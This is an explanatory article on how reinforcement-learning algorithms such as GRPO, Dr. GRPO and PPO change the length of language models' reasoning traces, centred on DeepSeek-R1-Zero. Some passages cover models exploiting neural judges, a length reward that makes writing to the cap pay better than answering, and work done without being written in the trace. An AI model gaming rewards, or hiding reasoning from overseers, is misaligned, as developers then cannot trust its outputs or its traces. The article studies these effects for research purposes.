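# How reinforcement learning lengthens and shortens the reasoning traces of language models

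## What is a reasoning trace, and how can reinforcement learning change its length?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have trained their models to write such traces using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and a scoring program rewards the ones that succeed. During this training the trace often grows, sometimes from a few hundred words to many thousands. When the reward also penalizes length, the trace shrinks, in some cases to nothing. Longer traces cost more to produce because every word takes computing time. Length also affects oversight, because people look first at the trace when they want to know how a model reached its answer.

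### Tokens, traces and answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a comma. The network takes in the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a series of choices that ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches its token limit. The end token is sampled like any other, so training can make it more or less likely.

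The reasoning trace and the answer are both just tokens to the network, and developers separate them by convention. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a prompt that asks the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and gave part of the reward for following this format. A program can then extract the answer and check it alone. Studies usually report response length, which counts the tokens of both parts. When the answer is short, such as a single number on a maths problem, the trace makes up nearly all of that length.

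### Why written steps add computation

Each run of the network does a limited amount of work. Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each work on the output of the layer below. A layer performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model.

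If a ball is hidden under one of five cups and the cups are swapped repeatedly, the ball's final position depends on every swap in order. A network that must answer immediately can shorten the work somewhat, for instance by combining neighbouring swaps. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no network with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through arbitrarily long lists of swaps. A model can avoid this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap, because the written position becomes part of the input and is available from the first layer of the next run.

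Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a trace, a transformer's depth limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. With $T$ written steps, that number rises to $T$, and a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) of size $T$ can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, and a shallow network solved it without a trace. On the other three tasks, which included composing permutations (the cups) and repeated squaring, networks without a trace needed great depth or failed, while networks with one needed only a small minimum depth to succeed.

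The number of steps in a trace also affects what a network can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a trace whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length extends the network's abilities very little. A trace that grows in proportion to the input lets the network recognise every pattern that a machine with finite memory can recognise, which is a clear new ability under standard conjectures. These proofs show what a network could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some evidence that trained models do use trace tokens to store intermediate values, much as a program uses variables, though it tested one small model on two synthetic tasks.

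### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write some reasoning, good or bad. For each training question, the system samples several complete responses, called rollouts, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Under an outcome reward, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model whose growing traces drew attention to the subject, was trained with nearly this reward. Its reward also covered the format of the tags, but it had no term for the content or length of the reasoning.

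A score of 1 or 0 carries no hint about which of the model's billions of weights to change. The policy gradient gets round this. "Policy" is the usual name for the model considered as a rule for choosing the next token, and the gradient is the direction in which to adjust its weights. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the rule from a single aim, to maximise the average reward $J$:

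$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the question, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gave that token, and $R$ for the reward of the whole rollout. For every token in the rollout, the method computes which change of weights would have made that token more likely. It adds up these changes, multiplies the sum by the reward, and averages over many rollouts. This makes successful text more probable without using any information about why an answer was right.

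With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule reinforces correct rollouts and does not update on incorrect ones. Training is also slow, because a success on an easy question counts as much as a success on a hard one. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the reward expected for that question. Subtracting a fixed baseline can make the estimate of the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. The average is unchanged because token probabilities sum to one, so no update can raise them all. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and the update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

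Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take a group of four in which only the first rollout is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. Subtracting it gives the centred advantages, 0.75 for the right rollout and −0.25 for each of the others, and these sum to zero. The standard deviation is

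$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.43,$$

so after the division the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If two of the four had been right, they would have come to 1 and −1: the rarer the success, the harder GRPO pushes towards it. If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every centred advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about correctness. Some later variants leave out the division, in which case the update uses 0.75 and −0.25 directly. Real groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16.

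### One score for every token

GRPO computes one advantage for each rollout and assigns it to every token in that rollout, whether or not the token helped. Suppose the correct rollout above has 600 tokens, of which 350 solve the problem, 150 restate the question and 100 repeat a check that had already succeeded. All 600 receive an advantage of 0.75. Similarly, if one of the wrong rollouts contains nineteen sound steps and an error in the twentieth, the tokens in all twenty steps receive −0.25.

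*OPPO* (2026) gives a more exact scheme, defining the ideal advantage of a token as the change it makes in the model's expected reward. If the chance of a right answer is 40% before a token and 70% after it, the token's advantage is 0.3. If the chance stays the same, the advantage is zero. These chances are hard to measure. VinePPO, a method described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), estimates them by going back to points inside a rollout, sampling new continuations from each and averaging their rewards, which requires much more generation. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, but such a model can be wrong.

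Uniform credit rewards padding when the answer is right and penalizes it when the answer is wrong. Padding that has no bearing on the answer appears in both cases, so over many rollouts the effects largely cancel, and uniform credit mostly adds noise. The more lasting effect is that an outcome reward gives the model no incentive to remove padding, unless a rollout reaches the length cap, the maximum number of tokens allowed in training, before it gives an answer. Length can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's loss by its number of tokens, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in length to that division.

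A reward that doesn't depend on length can still change the length of a trace, largely by changing the probability of the token that closes it. As a simplified case, suppose a model closes its trace with probability 0.10 at the end of each paragraph. Its traces will then average ten paragraphs. If continuing tends to turn wrong answers into right ones, the rollouts that continue receive higher advantages, and the probability of closing falls. At 0.05, the average trace has twenty paragraphs. A length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer responses, can raise the probability of closing and so shorten the traces.

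### Length, computation and deliberation

Saying that a model "thought more" can mean that its trace had more tokens, that the network performed more calculation, or that the model deliberated more. Deliberation here means working through the steps and alternatives on which the answer depends, whether or not they appear in the text. People often fail to distinguish these three meanings when they take a longer trace as a sign that a model thought more.

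Within one model, a longer trace takes more computation, because each new token requires another run of the network. Length is a less reliable guide to computation when comparing models, because they can use different amounts per token. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, found that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the problems right. A much larger Qwen model, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model wrote over four times as many tokens but did only a little over twice the computation, according to a rough estimate that multiplies tokens by the parameters used for each one.

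Models also settle on some tokens in earlier layers than others. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) read out the model's provisional prediction after each layer and noted where it stopped changing. Predictions of words like "and" often settled in the early layers, while predictions of the token after an equals sign kept changing until the late layers. They call the share of late-settling tokens the deep-thinking ratio. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for token count. The measure is promising but not yet well established, because each correlation rests on only five groups of responses, and for one model on one benchmark the ratio's correlation with accuracy was −0.66. The negative correlation for token count also does not mean that writing more causes errors. *Reasoning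 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that harder logic puzzles produced both longer traces and more mistakes, and that token count had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how efficiently the reasoning was organised.

Extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three tuples of numbers in a list add up to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when it first produced a row of dots, because each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate. The model learned to use the dots only from specially constructed training examples, and dots help only with work that can be done in parallel, because a dot cannot carry a written result into the next step.

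Commercial models of that period gained nothing from such filler, but newer ones can benefit from it. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without a trace, it solved 45% of them without filler text and 51% when given filler text first.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning happens mostly in the text or in the network's hidden states, the internal values that pass from layer to layer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the hidden states and treat the trace as a partial report. Part of the evidence is that hidden states can reveal whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches it. Wang concedes that most experiments change the text, the hidden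 states and the amount of computation at once, so they are poor tests of which account is right. The theorem of Li and colleagues also limits the hidden-state view, because when a task needs more successive steps than the network's depth allows, some of them have to pass through the written tokens.

Models may do a good deal of work that they don't write down. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Opus 4.5 without a trace solved half of the maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, although Opus 4.5 estimated the human times itself. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to work out elementary steps internally and write out only the crucial ones. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI hides the model's native traces, so the study had to induce substitutes.

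Suppose training cuts a model's traces from 2,000 tokens to 200 and its accuracy stays the same. The missing 1,800 tokens may have been padding, steps that the network now performs in its layers, or a weighing of alternatives that these questions never required. The token count is the same in every case, so it can't be used to tell whether the model has stopped deliberating or now does so without writing it out.

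## Why did traces grow in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and did the growth cause the gains?

DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The model began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had 671 billion parameters and had learned only to continue text, mostly from web pages and e-books. Developers usually fine-tune such a base model on written examples of good answers before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would narrow the range of strategies the model tried.

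### The run

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts over the 10,400 steps. The scoring program checked the answers to maths questions and ran the model's code for coding questions against test cases. This accuracy reward and the format reward for using the tags had equal weight. DeepSeek-AI chose not to have a neural network judge the reasoning, because models tend to exploit such a judge's errors during long training runs.

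The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The average response length on the training questions climbed steadily over the same period, and DeepSeek-AI says the model wrote hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem.

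The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, accuracy at the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. At the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%. Longer traces could explain this pattern by letting the model carry out more steps, but so could any improvement in mathematical skill, since the easy problems left little room for progress.

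### The higher cap at step 8,200

DeepSeek-AI writes that the growth was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". It also reports that raising the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 made both response length and accuracy jump.

The claim of intrinsic adaptation holds up for the first 8,200 steps, nearly four fifths of the run, because responses grew while the cap stayed the same. The claim is too strong for the remaining steps, since doubling the cap was an external modification and DeepSeek-AI itself attributes the jump to it. Even for the earlier period, "intrinsic" only rules out an external cause, without identifying what in the training made responses longer. Longer attempts may have been right more often, so that training reinforced them, but Liu and colleagues argue that the length normalisation in GRPO also contributed.

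Some of the jump may have happened without any learning. A rollout that reaches the cap stops before it gives an answer, so it can't earn the accuracy reward. Suppose a tenth of the rollouts were stopping at 32,768 tokens and would otherwise have ended at 50,000. Doubling the cap would then raise the average length by about 1,700 tokens before training had changed any weights. If the accuracy tests used the same cap, some test attempts that had been cut off would now reach an answer, and accuracy would rise too. From then on, training could also reinforce solutions longer than 32,768 tokens, which had never earned a reward.

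The change of cap is the closest the run came to an experiment on length. It suggests that this model needed more than 32,768 tokens for some problems. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier growth, when most rollouts were presumably well under the cap. A proper test would need a second run that kept the old cap to the end, and the original run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

### The "aha moment"

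Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek-AI presented this as evidence that the model had learned to rethink its work without being taught to. The published extract ends while the model is repeating the same squaring, so readers can't tell whether the second attempt went better.

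DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Both results are hard to interpret, because a response several times longer would contain several times as many of these words even if its style had not changed, and the spikes in "wait" came at about the time that DeepSeek-AI doubled the cap.

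Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. When they gave it 500 MATH questions with the R1-Zero prompt, one response included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The finished R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but they found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

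The base model probably picked up the habit from its training text. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that this text included a lot of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero's method depended on such material, the company applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The method therefore works on a model that was not trained on o1's output, although its training text may have included worked solutions in which people check and correct themselves.

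Other groups disagree about whether such behaviour appears suddenly. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Reflective words became more common gradually, and some reflection was visible by the tenth training step, so they concluded that there was probably no sudden "aha moment". In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) report an "aha moment", which they define as a sudden leap in reasoning patterns. Their evidence is the share of similar keywords in the responses of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the base model already used these words, and training made them more frequent.

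Counting words is also a poor way to measure reasoning. In the puzzle experiment, responses containing "verify" scored above average, while those containing "recheck" scored below it. Responses with "re-evaluate" did much better than those with "reevaluate", though the spelling makes no difference to the quality of the reasoning. Xie and colleagues note that the model almost never used the unhyphenated spelling, so the score for "reevaluate" is based on very few responses.

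### Growth without gains, and gains without growth

Length and accuracy rose together in R1-Zero and in other runs. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, whose responses averaged about 500 tokens. As the responses grew, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. The team first capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, to cut off the gibberish that base models often produce early in training, and gradually raised the cap to about 20,000. The low cap did not stop the responses from growing. DeepSeek-AI trained the same base model for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0%.

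So the correlation is reproducible, but it could still have several explanations. Longer traces may have made the answers better. Training may instead have taught the model better methods, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, which take more words. Or the length may have grown for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

DeepSeek-AI's early experiments show that longer traces are not enough to improve accuracy. It first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses got longer but tended to be repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter maths model described above did improve. A model's existing knowledge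 of mathematics probably matters as well.

Xie and colleagues also found that length and accuracy don't always rise together. Both rose in their main run. Average response length grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens in 1,000 steps, and the finished model solved 89% of the puzzles, compared with 19% for the starting model. They then compared two other runs that used the same algorithm and starting model. Accuracy improved considerably in one run while responses became slightly shorter, but it did not improve in the other, even though responses kept growing.

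The two runs also differed in their training settings and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison doesn't establish why one succeeded and the other failed. Still, one run improved while its responses shrank, which is enough to show that improvement doesn't require growth. Xie and colleagues also call the growth a likely side effect of the training dynamics, but two runs on logic puzzles are weak evidence for such a general claim.

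Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy could improve without longer traces. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and gave it further reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.67% to 39.33% while the responses became slightly shorter. But the model's responses were already long before this training, averaging about 7,000 tokens when it got an AIME problem right and 13,400 when it got one wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had copied redundant steps from its teacher and that training removed some of them. The result shows that the model didn't need longer traces to improve from that starting point, but not that short traces would have been enough.

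The starting point seems to explain much of the difference between these runs. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 50,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, and another on about 5,000 examples they had assembled to include verification and reflection. The first model's responses were long at the start of reinforcement learning, and their length then fluctuated or fell. The second model's responses started short and grew steadily. Accuracy improved in both. Whether traces grow during training may depend largely on whether the model starts out writing less or more than the task requires.

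During the preparation, before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the 5,000 assembled examples nearly doubled the average response on MATH problems, from 630 to 1,151 tokens, but lowered accuracy from 47% to 20%. Fine-tuning on the 50,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the average length to 5,078 tokens and accuracy to 83%. Both sets of examples made the model write more, so the content of the extra text must have mattered.

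Changing the training prompt can also change response length without much effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a short prompt like R1-Zero's and once with a long prompt that described how to reason and even recommended phrases such as "wait" and "double check". The two models performed about equally well, but the one trained with the long prompt wrote shorter responses.

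### Rewarding length directly

If longer traces cause better answers, then training a model to write longer ones should improve its accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this by trying five ways of encouraging length. The most direct was to add length to the reward:

$$R_i = \frac{L_i}{L_{\max}} + c_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length term never exceeds 1, so a right answer always scores at least as well as a wrong one, and the formula seems to put correctness first.

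It still gives the model an incentive to write longer responses when it is wrong. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong and fill a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the available length. Their rewards are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. The average is −0.375, so the longest response has an advantage of 0.375 before any further scaling, and training makes it more likely. Under a plain outcome reward, all four would receive the same reward and have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

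The formula can even make it worthwhile not to answer. If a response that hits the cap counts as wrong, it earns −1 for the missing answer and 1 for its length, a total of 0. A response that stops at a quarter of the cap, with probability $p$ of being right, earns on average

$$0.25 + p - (1 - p) = 2p - 0.75.$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is less than 37.5%. On a hard problem, the model can earn a higher expected reward by writing until it reaches the length limit than by giving its best guess.

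The other methods were less direct:

- One trained only on questions for which the right answers were longer on average than the wrong ones.
- Another picked out the longest right response and the shortest wrong response to a question, and trained on both if the right one was longer.
- A third left out responses that had hit the cap, so that they no longer counted as failures.
- The last rewarded "reasoning actions", which in practice meant a bonus for words such as "however", "wait" and "verify". The bonus reached its maximum at 20 such words.

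All five methods lengthened the responses, the direct length reward most of all. Leaving out the cut-off responses had a limited effect. Every method except the bonus for reasoning actions hurt accuracy. Chen and colleagues read samples of the output and found that as responses grew, fewer finished before the cap. They conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not a cause, and that it should emerge from training without being rewarded directly.

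The experiment shows only that rewarding length is a bad way to train a model under a fixed cap. If accuracy fell because responses ran out of space, the harm came from unfinished answers, and a higher cap might have removed some of it. The results don't show what would happen to a model that wrote longer traces and always had room to finish.

It is also unclear why the bonus for reasoning actions was harmless. It may have encouraged useful steps, or the reason may be that it stopped increasing after 20 keywords, whereas the length reward kept increasing up to the cap. A length reward that levelled off early might also have been harmless, but Chen and colleagues did not include one among their five methods. Nor do they claim that the bonus made the model more accurate than ordinary training would have.

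### One long trace or many short ones

Some evidence still suggests that longer traces helped R1-Zero solve problems. DeepSeek-AI compared its later model, DeepSeek-R1, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write a long trace, on 366 problems from competitions held in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. When GPT-4o answered each problem 16 times and DeepSeek-AI scored the most common answer, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but barely improved. On AIME 2024, 64 attempts per problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

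The likely reason is that separate attempts can't build on one another. In a single long trace, the model can use an earlier result, or notice a mistake and go back. This fits the proofs that written steps let a network carry out longer sequences of dependent calculations. The comparison rules out the number of tokens as the only explanation for the gap, but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ in training and mathematical knowledge as well as response length, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek-R1 would lose if it had to reason more briefly.

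The most plausible explanation for R1-Zero is that training made a capable base model better at using long traces, so accuracy and length rose together. On this view, some of the hardest problems needed the extra length, as the jump at step 8,200 suggests, but it would have achieved little if what the model wrote had not also improved. It is still unknown how much of the rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% required longer traces. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model under different length caps, low enough to limit growth from the start, and compare their accuracy after the same number of steps.

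## How much of the growth comes from the training algorithm?

Responses can grow during training because longer ones earn more reward. They can also grow because of how the algorithm converts rewards into weight updates, even when the extra tokens don't improve accuracy. Several groups have traced the second kind of growth to particular terms in the training formulas. Most of these terms look like minor details, such as the number used to divide a sum, so researchers can test them fairly easily by changing one and retraining the model.

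### Dividing by length

In the plain policy gradient, every token of a rollout carries the rollout's full advantage. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group, so a token in rollout $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

Take again the group of four rollouts in which one is right, where each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.25 before any division by the standard deviation. If one of them has 200 tokens and another has 800, their tokens get weights of

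$$\frac{-0.25}{200} = -0.00125 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-0.25}{800} \approx -0.00031.$$

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's length bias to its dividing each answer's advantage by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is four times as long as another, training pushes down each of its tokens only a quarter as hard. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. With an advantage of 0.75, each token gets 0.00375 in a 200-token answer and 0.00094 in an 800-token answer.

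Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this account covers only the denominator. The numerator also grows with length, because a longer response has more tokens to add up. They are right that the two failures end up with the same total weight, −0.25 each. But the plain policy gradient would give −0.25 to every token, so the totals would be −50 for the short failure and −200 for the long one.

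A cleaner way to see the effect is to ask what reward the altered rule would maximise. If the baseline $b$ stays fixed, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The right-hand side is the GRPO update, apart from the standard deviation and the limits on the size of each step. So GRPO behaves as if each response's reward were its advantage divided by its length. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.00125 at 200 tokens and 0.00031 at 800, so a response that is going to fail is penalized less if it is long.

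Under this incentive, a model benefits only from making its wrong responses longer than its right ones. If right and wrong responses have the same length and all of them get longer, the right quarter loses exactly as much as the wrong three quarters gain, so there is no overall benefit. A model can learn to make its wrong responses longer if the trace itself shows signs of trouble, such as a contradiction or an abandoned approach. The effect on average length then depends on how often the model fails, because long failures dominate the average on questions it mostly gets wrong, while short successes dominate on questions it mostly gets right.

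### GRPO without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces each response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using questions from MATH, the R1-Zero prompt and a reward of 1 or 0.

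Under both algorithms, responses got longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks the two models were about equally accurate, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong responses were much shorter, as the derivation implies they should be.

The pattern was similar with Llama-3.2-3B, which the team had first trained further on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, much as they had in R1-Zero. Under Dr. GRPO, the model kept its accuracy with much less growth in length. From the GRPO run alone, it would have seemed that the responses grew because longer reasoning improved accuracy.

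Both models are small, and Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by standard deviation. Removing the latter changes how much hard questions count in training, and hard questions tend to get long responses. A run that removed only the division by length would better isolate its effect. Shen and colleagues note that the correction also makes the gradient estimates noisier, presumably because a rollout of 8,000 tokens now contributes many more terms to the update than one of 200.

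This problem can also affect growth in runs that used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm with a second network for the baseline. The PPO formula contains no division by length, but Liu and colleagues checked the code of five popular open-source projects and found that all five divided by it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length, so dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning the lengths differ, and the division introduces a bias.

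It is not known whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective printed in the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, but the code may differ from the published formula, as it did in the PPO projects. The Dr. GRPO experiments show that dividing by length can make responses longer, but not that it did so in DeepSeek-AI's run.

### Averaging over the whole group

DAPO, a 2025 algorithm that many later studies build on, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, according to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026). Suppose the right rollout in the example has 400 tokens and the wrong ones have 200, 600 and 800, an average of 500. On the same scale as before, every token of every wrong rollout then gets −0.25/500, or −0.0005. DAPO therefore no longer shrinks the per-token penalty for long wrong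 rollouts or the per-token reward for long right ones.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, found that this change lengthened responses, whereas Dr. GRPO had shortened them. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, with a recipe that divides each response's loss by its length. When they switched to the token-level average, responses on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%.

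Wu and colleagues attribute the growth to the larger gradient that long responses receive. This can't be the whole explanation, because long failures also receive a larger gradient, which reduces their probability more strongly. A more likely reason is that their model already solved many of its training questions. For such a model, dividing by length mainly favours short successes, and the switch away from it removed that pressure. The base model in the Dr. GRPO comparison probably failed much more often, so dividing by length mainly reduced the penalty on its long failures. Testing this would require varying the success rate and the averaging rule in the same experiment.

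Giving tokens different weights within a response can also encourage padding. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a teacher model to find the first mistake in each wrong rollout, so that training can treat the sound reasoning before it more leniently than the rest. Their formula allows positive credit for that reasoning, but they set the credit to zero to avoid what they call length hacking. Positive credit would reward every correct sentence before the first mistake, including sentences the solution didn't need.

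### Why failure lengthens traces under PPO

Unlike GRPO, PPO can still update the model when every rollout for a problem fails, so Fatemi and colleagues used it to test the effect of failure alone. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer. Since none of them were correct, the growth can't have come from longer responses being right more often.

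Their explanation is a theorem about how PPO calculates advantages. After each token, the second network predicts the final reward. The difference between one prediction and the next is an error $\delta_t$, a measure of how far that token changed the outlook. At the last token the actual reward arrives, and the error is $R = r - V(s_{T-1})$, the reward minus the last prediction. A method called generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then gives each token a share of the errors that follow it:

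$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly set to 0.95. At that value, the last token receives all of the final error, the token before it receives 95%, and a token 100 places before the last receives about 0.6%.

The theorem assumes that only the last token brings a reward, that the predictions change by at most $\epsilon$ from one token to the next before that, and that $R$ has the same sign as the reward. If $\lambda$ is below 1 and the program averages the loss over the $T$ tokens of the response, then

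$$\text{average loss} \;\propto\; -\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{R}{T} + e, \qquad |e| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda},$$

where $e$ collects the errors in the earlier predictions.

The factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is the sum of the decaying shares, which is 20 when $\lambda$ is 0.95. If the final error is −1, the first term is 20/200 = 0.1 for a response of 200 tokens and 20/800 = 0.025 for one of 800. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the longer failure. If the final error is +1, the values are −0.1 and −0.025, and training favors the shorter success.

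Much of this is again due to the length division, since the $1/T$ comes from averaging the loss over the response. But the decay also favors longer responses once a trace is certain to fail. A token that ends the response at that point receives the full penalty, while one followed by a hundred more tokens receives only 0.6% of it, so training discourages stopping more than continuing. If most rewards are negative, most rollouts have this effect. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 applies the whole final error to every token and removes length from the main term. However, the possible prediction error then grows with the length of the response, and Fatemi and colleagues report that training becomes slower and less stable.

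The theorem guarantees less for long responses, because its main term shrinks as $T$ grows while the bound on the error stays the same. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and a final error of size 1, the main term is guaranteed to exceed the error only below 100 tokens, though in practice errors of opposite sign will partly cancel. The pressure toward longer responses also depends on the second network's predictions being wrong. If it had learned to predict −0.5 on these hopeless problems, $R$ would be zero and failure would create no such pressure. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to this network keeps its predictions from reaching the true reward.

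They also plot the loss against response length. The loss falls as responses get longer, which they treat as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The plot is weaker evidence than they suggest, because averaging over more tokens makes the loss smaller by construction. It would have fallen whatever had made the responses longer. The stronger evidence is that responses grew even though the model had only failures to learn from.

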